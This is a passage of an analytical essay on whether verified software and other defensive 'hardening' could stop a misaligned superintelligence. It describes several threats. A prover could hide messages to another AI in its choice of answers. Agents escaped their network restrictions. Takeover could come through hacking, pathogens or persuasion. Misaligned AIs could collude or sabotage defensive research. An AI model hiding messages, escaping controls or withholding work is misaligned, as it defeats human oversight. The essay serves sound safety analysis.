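### Is an AI that only writes proofs passively safe?

Dalrymple's concession covers plans that act on the whole world. An AI that only writes proofs about software might be much safer, and Yudkowsky has shown some sympathy for this idea. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes him saying, in a debate with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, that if an AI could save the world just by proving theorems, this line of research would "immediately trump everything else". He thought it might be possible to build a "shallow" prover that learned vast numbers of simple patterns by practising against itself, without thinking about people or its own existence.

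He was not sure it would work. People prove theorems with mental abilities that evolved for making tools and dealing with other people. An AI that learned mathematics as deeply as people do might therefore acquire more general abilities.

Yudkowsky's main doubt was whether any theorem would save the world. In a later discussion, he said that if people could state such a theorem, they would be much closer to survival than they are. Hardening supplies a very large number of modest theorems rather than a single world-saving one. Each states that a particular program resists a particular class of attack. For hardening, then, his doubt is whether all of them together would be enough.

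Claude and Gemini, which wrote the largest software proofs of 2026, are general models rather than shallow provers. They also hold conversations, write programs and look for flaws in them. According to the call for proposals from Ammann's programme, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. Anyone with access to such a model can ask it for an attack instead of a proof, unless its developer prevents this.

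Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) predicts that AI will make software much more secure in the long run, but will increase the danger in the short run because finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing one.

Even a prover with no other abilities could be dangerous if misused. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* proposes using one to earn more than $100 billion, which would pay for an intelligence agency that watched for dangerous AI research. The agency would first use the prover to attack the most widely used forms of cryptography. The author meant this as a way to save the world, but a criminal could use the prover the same way.

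A misaligned prover might also try to do harm through its choice of answers. A proof checker can verify a proof regardless of the AI's goals, as Tegmark and Omohundro emphasise, but many different answers may pass. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a 2022 proposal for using an untrusted AI, warns that reading the AI's certificate gives the AI freedom to choose which one to provide.

How much freedom the AI has depends on the task. Suppose developers ask it to prove that an existing program is safe, and a machine checks the proof and then deletes it. The developers learn only whether the proof passed, so the AI controls one bit of information. If they instead ask it to write a new program, and there are 1,000 places where it can choose between two equally acceptable ways of writing the code, it can produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ versions that all pass the check. Its choice of version could hide a 1,000-bit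 message, about 125 characters long, which might be enough to pass instructions to another AI.

Ammann proposes also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. If this is too difficult, developers can limit how much information the AI's choice of answer can carry. Uniqueness is unrealistic for most software, because countless programs can meet any useful specification. But developers could use a simple, trusted tool to rewrite the code in a standard form, which would remove many of the AI's choices. Verifying existing software also leaves the AI less freedom than writing a replacement, although it regains some with each repair.

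These precautions would make a misaligned prover much safer to use, but only while they worked, so a superhuman prover behind a checker would be like Yudkowsky's nuclear core rather than his passively safe sponge. Current models come closer to passive safety because they seem unable to destroy the world, as the limited harm from OpenAI's escaped agents suggests. They are probably weak enough for Yudkowsky's purposes if "dangerous" means able to end human civilisation, but they are not if it includes breaking into a hospital or a bank.

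### Did hardening ever need AI?

HACMS protected a helicopter without modern AI. If people could have secured the rest of the world's software the same way, hardening would be something they could "just go do", and it would not meet Yudkowsky's condition that the act has to wait for AI.

Ammann's call for proposals puts the verification of seL4 at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or 2.9 person-years per thousand lines. At that rate, verifying the 30 million lines of Linux would have taken roughly 87,000 person-years, or about $17 billion at $200,000 per person-year. Verifying a billion lines of important software would have cost about $580 billion. People have considered spending on this scale before. Ahead of 2000, Gartner estimated that fixing the Y2K problem worldwide would cost $300 billion to $600 billion.

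Very few people knew how to verify software, which would have been a bigger obstacle than money. A thousand experts would have needed 87 years to verify Linux, and other programmers would have rewritten most of it by then. This estimate is also optimistic, because proofs have usually become harder to write as systems have grown.

If AI reduces the human effort by a factor of 20, as it seems to have done for small systems, the same thousand experts would need a little over four years for Linux. Money alone could not have made that difference quickly, and for software, AI would make it without outthinking anyone. In biology, however, an AI that could write a sound model of what an unfamiliar protein does in the body would also be much better at designing harmful proteins.

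### Three roles for hardening

Hardening could be the pivotal process, if it left the world so well defended that no later AI could destroy it. It could support another process, such as an international halt, by preventing disasters while governments negotiated and by helping them check each other's promises. Or it could replace a pivotal process, if defences and Christiano's other contributions kept the risk so low that nobody ever needed to make one decisive change.

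These roles fare differently against Yudkowsky's three conditions for a weak pivotal act:

| Role of hardening | Safety | Sufficiency | Need for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pivotal process itself | Probably not, if it has to cover biology and people as well as software | Only if the defences hold against every later AI | Yes |
| Support for another process | Roughly, with supervised models like those of 2026 | No, since something else has to end the acute risk period | Yes, because there are too few experts |
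| Substitute for a pivotal process | In part, since Christiano also relies on strong aligned AI | Not by Yudkowsky's test, but the risk might stay low | Yes |

No role clearly meets all three conditions, so hardening does not refute Yudkowsky's claim. When hardening is the whole process, an AI weak enough to be safe may be too weak to do enough. Thousands of copies of a modest AI can verify a great deal of software, because the work is mostly long and repetitive. Defending against everything else a superintelligence might try would require anticipating it, and running more copies may not help much with that. Whether this limitation matters depends on how much damage a superintelligence could do without breaking into any computers.

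As a substitute for a pivotal act, hardening does not pass Yudkowsky's test and is not meant to, because its supporters do not accept that one change has to prevent every later catastrophe. They may be right, but their approach works only if the yearly risk keeps falling for as long as anyone can build a dangerous AI.

Hardening's most realistic role is to support another process, and one version of this might produce a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim. Ammann suggests that a proof could show that a cluster of chips had not exceeded an agreed amount of computing when training a model. Suppose governments want to halt the development of superintelligence but cannot agree because nobody trusts the monitoring. A weak AI then helps engineers build verified monitoring equipment, and the governments sign an agreement. The halt is sufficient for as long as it holds, and the governments could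 not have agreed without the AI's help.

Scher and colleagues would dispute the premise, since they think the halt lacks political will, not technology. If they are right, the halt doesn't need AI, and verified monitoring would only make it more reliable. Until governments negotiate seriously, it will be hard to tell whether better monitoring would bring them to an agreement or they would find other reasons to refuse.

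## Would hardened infrastructure stop a misaligned superintelligence?

Hardening could end the acute risk period by itself only if it held against a misaligned superintelligence that somebody had already built. Nobody can test this in advance, so people argue from scenarios, military history and what weaker AIs do now. Most scenarios assume that superintelligence arrives within a few years, and both sides agree that slower progress would help defenders.

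### Why well-behaved AIs might not be enough

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, gives four reasons to doubt the common hope that safer AIs will stop any dangerous ones that appear. He argues that even powerful and well-intentioned AGIs would fail to do so in many scenarios.

One is that attack may be easier than defence. Breaching a dam takes far less work than building one.

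People may also not trust a good AGI enough to let it act. Suppose a defensive AI concludes from purchase records that a factory is making parts for a weapon. If the AI's operators cannot follow its analysis, they may wait for better evidence until it is too late. Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, add that a defensive AI would have to obey the law, because its owners are liable for what it does. A hostile AI could copy itself onto hacked servers and pay helpers with stolen money. The defender might have public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities, but these tend to work slowly.

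Byrnes also argues that defenders have to spread limited resources across protecting everyone's food, water, power and air, while an attacker can put all its effort into one of them. Finally, defenders need to prevent bad AGIs from arising. This could mean acting against developers who have not yet harmed anyone, and responsible organisations are reluctant to use AGI so aggressively.

Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He thinks the only feasible solutions may be extreme:

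- forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI
- relying on friendly AGIs that people could not correct or switch off
- building an enormous defence system after an AGI has already caused a catastrophe

He considers all of them unlikely to happen, partly because small mistakes in carrying them out could be disastrous.

The argument about trust is strong against an AI that has to make decisions during an attack, but much weaker against a verified firewall, because a proof checker checks the firewall's proof before anyone installs it. Cheap AI-written proofs also ease the shortage of resources for software, but people still have to manufacture and install every air filter.

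### When a defender would have to strike first

One reader of *AGI Ruin* tried to work out what conflict between AIs would have to be like for a pre-emptive pivotal act to be necessary. The answer was that at least one form of attack must have a certain combination of features. Let *O* mean that it favours the attacker over the defender, *I* that it favours the more intelligent side over the better-equipped side, and *C* that somebody can develop and use it cheaply or secretly. A defender has to strike first if some form of attack satisfies

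(*O* ∨ *I*) ∧ *C*.

A drone battle between two AIs, one more intelligent than the other, illustrates what *I* involves. If the less intelligent AI can make up for the difference with 10 per cent more drones, people and their AIs could win using the factories they already own, but those factories will not be enough if it needs a hundred times as many.

Nuclear weapons satisfy *O*, since there is little defence against them except the threat of retaliation. They don't satisfy *C*, because they require scarce uranium and large facilities that other countries can detect. This is why governments have been able to limit them to nine states. The nanotechnology in Yudkowsky's example would satisfy all the conditions, because an AI that knew how to make it might need only a few hundred dollars.

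The reader concluded that some form of attack probably does satisfy the formula, because the attacker chooses how to attack. If nine methods favour the defender and a tenth favours the attacker, the attacker will use the tenth. The answer can also change as new technology appears. Even if defenders are ahead when the first AIs capable of scientific research appear, the next generation of AIs may invent new weapons a few months later.

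Someone objected that Russia could choose any method of attack against Ukraine and still failed to conquer it. The reader replied that Russia wanted to take Ukraine over, and could have destroyed it with nuclear weapons. The reply is reasonable if a misaligned AI has no use for the people or places it attacks, but an AI that still needs human factories and workers would have to be more careful.

Otto and SammyDMartin reach a similar conclusion through their "single domain theorem". Safety engineers often layer imperfect defences so that each covers gaps in the others, an approach known as the Swiss cheese model. According to the theorem, this fails if an attacker can win in any single domain that is sufficient for takeover, such as biology or hacking. That is true almost by definition, so the useful question is whether any domain is sufficient, which Otto and SammyDMartin leave open. They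 think biology currently favours attackers strongly and cybersecurity favours them moderately, but they still recommend layered defences as the most promising strategy.

### Four routes to takeover

Some illustrative numbers show how much depends on whether one route is sufficient. Suppose a misaligned AI has four possible routes to power, with these chances of success:

- hacking infrastructure: 0.5
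- releasing a pathogen: 0.2
- persuading people to hand over control: 0.2
- using some technology that nobody foresaw: 0.1

If the routes are independent and any one is enough, the AI fails only if all four fail. Its chance of success is

1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.712, or about 71 per cent.

If verified software cuts the chance of hacking to 0.01, the total falls to 1 − (0.99 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9), or about 43 per cent. A perfect proof that made hacking impossible would leave it at 42 per cent, so further work on software would barely reduce the total. To get it below 5 per cent, defenders would have to bring all four routes down to about 1.3 per cent each.

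The result is very different if the AI needs to succeed at both hacking and releasing a pathogen, for example because it must disable the systems that would detect the disease. Its chance of success is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 per cent, and the same hardening cuts it to 0.2 per cent.

The routes might also not be independent, because a more capable AI would be better at all of them. In the extreme case, capability alone decides the outcome, so any AI that could succeed by a harder route could also succeed by an easier one.

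| Assumption | Before hardening | After hardening against hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Any route is enough, and routes are independent | 71% | 43% |
| Any route is enough, and capability alone decides | 50% | 20% |
| Hacking and a pathogen are both needed | 10% | 0.2% |

Byrnes and Yudkowsky have something like the first two rows in mind, with higher chances of success on every route. If a superintelligence had a 90 per cent chance of success on each of the three routes other than hacking, hardening against hacking would still leave it with about a 99.9 per cent chance overall. People who expect defence to work usually assume that a takeover has several stages, all of which must succeed.

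The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gives some support to the idea of stages. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk et al., 2026) describes how the agents used previously unknown software flaws to get past network restrictions and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Everything the agents did outside depended on getting past those restrictions, so enforcing them with verified software could have prevented it. But a superintelligence whose owners had already connected it to the internet could skip that step.

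### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

The most detailed case that defence can hold is a response to *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast published by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in April 2025. In its worse ending, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 is running much of the world by 2030. It releases a dozen slow-acting pathogens in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

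In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) accepts the scenario's rapid progress for the sake of argument but objects that only the attacker seems to benefit from it. In the scenario, AI cures cancer and ageing by 2029, yet people in 2030 are almost as easy to kill as they are today. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

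Buterin estimates that a combination of measures could reduce the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20. Cleaner air might cut transmission fourfold, telling people within hours that they are infected might cut it threefold, and strengthening the immune system might add a factor of 1.5, for a total of 18. A person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction would lower this to between 0.67 and 1, just enough to stop the disease from spreading, but a tenfold reduction would not be enough. The estimate also assumes that the measures do not overlap, and a pathogen designed by a superintelligence could be harder to contain than measles. Buterin has a stronger argument against the "quiet" part of the attack, since widespread sequencing of viruses in the environment would probably reveal a new one before it had infected nearly everyone.

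Buterin expects cybersecurity to eventually favour defenders, because developers with strong AI will find or rule out bugs in their software before releasing it. He makes exceptions for unimportant software, where people will prefer new features to security, and for flaws that arise because people's intentions are hard to state. He thinks neither exception applies to questions such as whether an attacker can take control of a machine that keeps people alive. The large verified libraries of 2026 have made his prediction more plausible than when he made it.

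These defences do not have to guarantee victory. Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already has a powerful position to lose. Suppose an AI expects a 70 per cent chance of getting what it wants by waiting, and expects to lose everything if it attacks and fails. It should attack only if its chance of success is above 70 per cent. Hardening that lowers this chance from 90 to 60 per cent would prevent the attack, even though the attack would probably still have succeeded.

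Deterrence works less well on an AI with little to lose. Otto and SammyDMartin quote the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that a model due for replacement within months might have to rebel as soon as it had any chance of success.

Buterin states three conditions that his defences depend on:

- Consensus-1 must not control all the local police forces and other authorities responsible for physical security.
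- It must not be able to hack everyone's defences at once.
- It must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Verified software directly helps only against hacking. Buterin admits that his biological defences don't cover mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules) or mosquito-sized killer drones. He thinks neither would give an attacker a sudden, clean victory.

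### Who would build the defences?

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that careful preparation could stop any particular attack, including the pathogens in his scenario. He also suspects that a real conflict would be messier than the one he described. His main objection is that there might be no trustworthy AI to prepare the defences. In his scenario, companies merge or drive rivals out of business until two groups of AIs, one American and one Chinese, do nearly all advanced research. Both groups are misaligned, and they make a deal.

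Abram Demski, another participant in the discussion, applied this point to hardening. He argued that if people needed some technology to prevent a takeover, the AIs they relied on could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. A proof checker would reject a poor version, but it cannot make an AI provide a proof that the AI is withholding.

Tom Davidson suggested a test for this kind of sabotage. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts listed an excellent idea that the AI missed, this would be evidence of misalignment, and the company could train the behaviour away. Kokotajlo replied that organisations neglect good ideas all the time without anyone concluding that they are evil. An AI could run many impressive projects and leave out only the few that threatened its plans.

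Defenders can avoid some of this problem by working early. If a model that poses little danger today helps prove that a system is secure, the proof will still hold even if later models are misaligned. This works only for systems that people have already thought to harden, and defenders would have to keep later AIs from replacing the proven software.

Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how much of a lead an attacker would need. Kokotajlo thinks a friendly AI six months behind a hostile one would probably lose. He would be more optimistic if several companies were within three months of the leader, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than that. Davidson thinks a six-month gap would matter much less, because building either the defences or the machinery for a takeover would take years. His argument is more convincing for factories and air filters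 than for software, which an AI could attack within hours of finding a flaw.

A country with hardened infrastructure might still lose a war. In Kokotajlo's example, even if France's power grid and networks could resist superintelligent hacking, France would still have to defeat an overwhelming army of robots made in the United States and China. Buterin's answer is to avoid putting all military and police power under one AI. Lukas Finnveden supported having several companies supply military AI, but worried that their systems could all turn out misaligned and cooperate against people.

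Davidson asked why misaligned AIs would cooperate with each other rather than with people. People could reward an AI that exposed the others, and they have courts and contracts to make their promises believable. Finnveden answered that people are unlikely to offer enough, and that they might not be able to tell which of several superintelligent AIs was lying. Another participant, Thane Ruthenis, thought any agreement would be worthless because people could not enforce it. A superintelligence might offer a mathematical proof of its good faith, but exploit a bug in the proof checker or prove a statement that people misunderstood. Using a short proof checker makes such bugs less likely, but it does not stop people from misunderstanding what was proved.

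### Does new technology favour attackers?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) doubts that AI will suddenly give attackers the advantage, because earlier technologies did not. The share of the world's population killed in war each year shows no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, even though armies went from swords to aircraft. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s without hackers overwhelming the internet. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, with no noticeable increase in biological attacks. Tabarrok suggests this is because attackers also have to defend. For example, invaders must hold the land they take, and hackers need secure computers.

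Ben Stewart replied that deaths in war are a poor measure of whether attack or defence is easier. Cannons made castles far less useful, while machine guns and barbed wire helped defenders in the First World War. Changes like these affect whether and how people fight, so the balance can shift without any trend in the death rate.

O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, raises what is probably the most important objection, that a temporary advantage may be enough for a takeover. Many societies have been wiped out or permanently conquered by a stronger one, and it did not help them if the conqueror later faced an equal rival. He adds that an AI might not need protection from its own weapons. If it made the air unbreathable, people would need sealed shelters, but machines could keep working.

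History also provides little evidence about weapons that nobody had a reason to use. The essayist Gwern pointed out that nuclear powers could have built bombs designed to make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable. They did not, because sane governments want habitable land after a war. Fewer than ten governments have ever had that choice, too few to show how a misaligned AI would behave.

A follow-up essay, *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance*, gives a better reason to expect defenders to recover. If $10,000 of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy would pay almost $10 billion for anything that reliably stopped them. Defenders can afford to spend more when an attack threatens something more valuable. But money helps only if defenders know about the threat in time and an effective defence exists.

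Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, suggest that the advantage can shift as both sides invest more. In their models of ground invasions and of attacks on undiscovered software flaws, growing investment favours attackers at first and defenders later. For example, if a program has 200 flaws and each side independently finds a share *p* of them, the attacker can expect to find 200 × *p* × (1 − *p*) flaws that the defender has missed. As investment raises *p*, this number grows until *p* reaches one half, then shrinks.

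| Share of flaws each side finds | Expected flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 90% | 18 |
| 99% | 2 |
| 99.9% | 0.2 |

If AI raised both sides from 5 to 50 per cent, attackers would gain a great deal. Beyond 50 per cent, further progress would favour defenders, but it would take a long time to make them safe. At 99 per cent, the attacker would still have about an 86 per cent chance of finding at least one usable flaw, and at 99.9 per cent about 18 per cent. Formal verification offers a way to reach the bottom of the table without finding the flaws one by one.

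Evidence from 2026 suggests that defenders can gain from better AI if they get it first. In April, Anthropic gave a group of large American companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared their software with that of Chinese and Russian technology companies, which had no access. The companies with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 per cent.

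The fall is less impressive than it sounds because the number of exploited flaws did not change. A company that went from 14 exploited flaws out of 1,000 to 14 out of 2,500 would show nearly the same improvement. The companies removed many flaws that attackers might have found later, but there is no sign yet that attackers succeeded less often. Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the fixes.

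Heldt and colleagues directly tested how well AI systems attack and repair software, using flaws whose solutions were not public. The systems scored higher at repair in two of five software environments and higher at attack in the other three. In 92 of 524 test intervals, or about 18 per cent, the first attack had been stopped but another worked. The researchers chose software they knew well, so these proportions may not apply elsewhere, but the result shows that software can remain vulnerable after a repair has passed one test.

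Averages like these can also hide the weakest targets. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes poorly funded organisations with old computer systems, which face attackers with better AI but cannot use AI defences. An attacker that needs only one way in would start with these organisations.

### Persuasion

Verified infrastructure does little to stop an AI that can persuade people to do what it wants. Wei Dai raised this problem in the discussion below Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI*. He imagined living in an impregnable fortress while a misaligned AI sent him a philosophical argument that was extremely convincing but wrong. If the argument led him to replace his own goals with the AI's, he would still own the fortress, but it would no longer protect anything he had cared about. The AI could do the same to one of his robots, which might then serve the AI while believing that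 it still served him. A specification that ruled this out would have to define what it means to subvert a mind, and Wei Dai saw no way to do that without first understanding what goals are.

Omohundro agreed that such questions matter but thought they could wait. He expected AI-driven hacking, impersonation and fake news to overwhelm voting, banking and communication first, and argued that people need formally verified rules to withstand them. He suggested starting with precise versions of existing procedures, such as voting systems and prediction markets, which let people bet on future events. Wei Dai answered that proving a voting system correct would not stop an AI from manipulating the voters, and he did not see how such a modest aim could be an alternative to pausing AI development. Omohundro replied that this was only the first stage, and that later stages could put absolute limits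 on the world's computing power and on AI self-improvement.

Wei Dai has the stronger argument here. A verified election system would count votes accurately even if an AI had manipulated the voters. Limits on computing power might prevent such an AI from existing, but they would do so by controlling AI development rather than by hardening the systems an AI could attack.

AI can already out-persuade human experts in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with 6,923 people in which AI competed against canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. Among people who initially opposed a policy, AI persuaded 48 per cent to support it, while the groups of human persuaders persuaded 24 to 34 per cent. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising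 money for charity.

The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This suggests a partial defence, since a messaging service could enforce such limits with verified software. The service would have to apply them to everyone it could not identify as human, and an AI could get around them by using many accounts. A superintelligence might also have advantages that do not depend on speed.

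Buterin's proposed defence is a personal AI that is loyal to its user and points out manipulation. Yudkowsky was sceptical of this kind of plan, asking where he could find the AI that talks people out of psychosis caused by other AIs, and why nobody had built it beforehand.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) later tested something close to Buterin's idea. In the study, 120 people made decisions, such as whom to hire or how to invest, while talking to an AI. In some conversations the AI had a hidden goal, such as gaining access to all the files in the person's home folder, and it succeeded 65.4 per cent of the time. This fell to 30.4 per cent when a second AI, the "warden", watched the conversation and sent the person private warnings. The warden was a weaker model than the manipulator, which is encouraging because people may have to rely on older AIs to protect them from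 newer ones. However, the warden also made people somewhat too suspicious of honest AIs.

A success rate of 30.4 per cent is still far too high if one mistake could be fatal. If any one of five officials could hand over control, and each had a warden, an AI would have about an 84 per cent chance of persuading at least one. If the institution required all five to agree, the chance would fall to 0.304⁵, or about 0.3 per cent, assuming the officials decided independently. Officials rarely do, and an argument that convinced one might convince the rest. Still, verified software can enforce a rule requiring several approvals, so that persuading one official would not be enough.

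### Money, insiders and unknown technology

An AI could also gain power by lawful means. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs no more capable than people could be dangerous if they came to outnumber people and control more resources. Such AIs could trade, start companies, sell better products and fund politicians. Hardened banks and property registers would protect the AIs' earnings. Otto and SammyDMartin point out that defensive AIs bound by the law could not intervene in a takeover that broke no laws.

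This route would probably be slow, and people could see parts of it happening. An AI-run company that started with $1 million and doubled its wealth every three months would have about $1 trillion after five years. Governments could respond with taxes, ownership rules or limits on what AIs may control, as long as the companies had not already gained too much influence over them. By closing off quick attacks, hardening might push an AI towards this slower route and give people more time to notice.

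Insiders are a more immediate problem, because a secure system is supposed to accept commands from the people authorised to use it. An engineer could disable a safeguard for money or out of conviction. The AI could also be an insider. In *AI 2027*, the company that built the misaligned AI and the American government both trust it, so it doesn't need to break into the systems they let it run. Verified access controls would then allow its commands as they would any other authorised user's. Owners could limit what any single account can do, but only if they were willing to distrust an AI that seemed to be serving them well.

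The hardest route to judge is technology that nobody has thought of. Demski argued that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any that people could describe, so finding flaws in one scenario after another proves little. *Resources for Chapter 6*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls trying to counter or contain a superintelligence a "dicey affair". These arguments are a serious reason for caution, but they do not show that such a method exists or that an AI could use it before anyone noticed. In December 2025, a Lawfare review said the book had not settled whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

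Omohundro proposes defending against unknown technology by proving that the most important systems are secure against any agent that obeys the laws of physics. The defender would not need to foresee how an attack would work, because the proof would cover every physically possible attack.

The devices he and Tegmark propose, which erase their keys when someone tampers with them, could protect secrets in this way or stop a missile from launching without authorisation. But a water supply has to keep running and people have to stay alive during an attack. An attacker with enough explosives can destroy any pumping station without learning any keys, so no proof from the laws of physics could guarantee that the water will keep flowing.

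## What is defensive technology worth if it does not settle the matter?

Hardened infrastructure may not stop a superintelligence, but it could still prevent disasters caused by weaker AIs and the people who misuse them. People first argued for building defences early against nanotechnology and engineered diseases, and verified software is one of the newer applications of that argument.

### Choosing which technologies come first

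In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He expected some people to violate bans on commercially valuable technologies. A ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer may work well enough despite some violations, but a single violation of a ban on nanobots that can replicate in the wild could be fatal. He thought people had more influence over the order in which technologies arrive than over whether they arrive. He wanted defences against nanotechnology in place before many independent powers could attack with it, and he wanted to promote vaccines, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

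Bostrom also listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, because he thought people would have to face its dangers eventually and it could help them defend against nanotechnology. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people would now call superintelligence defensive. In 2002 more people worried publicly about nanotechnology than about AI, and he wonders how much what people count as a defence depends on such fashions.

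Other cases are ambiguous too. A missile shield protects a country but may also make it readier to strike first, because it no longer fears retaliation. An army could vaccinate its own soldiers and then spread the disease. Nielsen accepts that some technologies clearly reduce risk, such as flame-retardant building materials. For the rest, he recommends regular reassessment by independent judges. He also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, because an imperfect ban can still be useful, just as house locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar.

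### Secure software for a world of many AIs

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann based a plan for surviving AI on secure software. They distrusted proposals to build one benevolent AI that would dominate the world, comparing them to the search for a perfect dictator. They wanted different people to deploy many AIs at the same time, for many purposes, so that the AIs would check one another as institutions do now. But an AI could ignore the rules if it could hack the systems that enforce them, so the plan requires secure computers.

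Peterson and colleagues believed that engineers had known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s. One is capability-based security, which lets a program use only the things for which it holds an unforgeable token. Attackers who take over a program with a token for one file get only that file. The obstacle was that a multi-trillion-dollar software industry had been built on other foundations. A small company could neglect security because attackers preferred larger targets, and by the time it had grown, it could afford to manage its weaknesses without fixing them. Peterson and colleagues suggested growing secure systems inside the existing ones, much as building codes require owners to reinforce old buildings against earthquakes when they renovate. They considered the software of the American power grid by far the most urgent thing to upgrade.

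They also predicted that software able to find new flaws on its own would end this comfortable situation, probably before AGI arrived. Models in 2026 can do this, so the warning was a good one. They expected organisations to respond to a major breach by spending more on familiar methods, because anything new would look too experimental in an emergency. This has partly happened. Most defenders have used AI to find and patch flaws faster, although Anthropic's 123 verified libraries are a large exception.

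The plan is less convincing against a sudden takeover by a single AI, which they agreed was more likely than a gradual transition. They argued that anyone able to give the first AI the right goal should also be able to prevent it from taking over, and could then distribute the technology widely. This assumes people can control the first AI, which is the problem the plan was meant to avoid.

### Buterin's brakes

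Vitalik Buterin proposed d/acc in a 2023 essay. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27* describes the essay as a response to the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto on techno-optimism and to "effective accelerationism", the movement for faster technological progress. The "d" stands for "defensive", "decentralised" and "democratic", and Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, explains why he wants all three. Without defence, he argues, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe, or somebody offers to protect them and never gives up power. If one authority controls the defences, that authority may become the danger. He also thinks that simply slowing technology down can't work forever, because whoever cheats gets ahead.

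Formal verification belongs to the cyber part of d/acc, alongside secure hardware and sandboxing, which confines a program so that it can't harm the rest of the computer. The other parts cover physical attacks, disease and misinformation. Blockchain developers already have a financial reason to verify their code, because a bug can let a thief empty an account within minutes. Buterin expects the tools they pay for to make society less vulnerable to cyberattacks, possibly including attacks by a superintelligent AI.

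The criticism he found most compelling was that fifty years might be enough to build all these defences, but AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three years after that. He therefore added two ways to slow the danger down.

He prefers legal liability. He would make users liable for harm they do with AI, and possibly also the companies that develop it or offer it as a service, since they are more likely to be able to pay. His most original suggestion is to make the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it to do something catastrophic. Suppose a water company faces a 1 per cent chance each year that an AI will hijack its pumps, and would then owe $50 million. Its expected cost is $500,000 a year, so it should be willing to spend up to that much each year on a firewall that would prevent the attack.

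Liability would give owners a reason to install verified software, which proofs alone do not. But the incentive weakens as disasters get larger. A company that would go bankrupt at $50 million has no financial reason to care whether the damage is $50 million or $50 billion, and nobody can sue after human extinction. Buterin also acknowledges that liability does not apply to armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

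Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years if he became convinced that something stronger was necessary. Every industrial AI chip would contain a component that stopped the chip unless it received three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could keep one army's chips running while stopping the rest. This resembles MIRI's proposed "off switch".

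How long the cut would delay developers depends on how fast algorithms improve. At the 60-fold annual rate in MIRI's catch-up analysis, developers would make up for a tenfold cut in less than seven months and a hundredfold cut in less than 14. Research would probably slow down with fewer chips, so the real delay could be longer. Buterin calls both measures stopgaps. He expects whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later, and he wants people to use the time to build more lasting defences.

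### Using AI before it becomes too dangerous

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith proposes using AI labour to improve three things that determine whether people can develop AI safely: their ability to make more capable systems safe, their ability to judge the risks, and their ability to hold back when the risks are too high. The first includes hardening the world against rogue AIs, and he thinks AI labour could radically improve cybersecurity if it can verify enough code. He puts even more weight on using AI for alignment research. He now works at Anthropic, as he notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which he wrote in a personal capacity.

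His argument rests on two feedback loops. Better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, and safe AI can speed up the research that makes the next AI safe. A problem arises if the capabilities loop runs faster than the safety loop.

Suppose researchers without AI's help need 12 months to build each new generation and 12 months to make it safe, and they do both at once. If AI makes the building ten times faster but the safety work only three times faster, a generation takes 1.2 months to build and four months to make safe. After five generations, the safety work is 14 months behind. Developers could keep safety work from falling behind by waiting 2.8 months before starting each new generation, or by making AI equally useful for safety.

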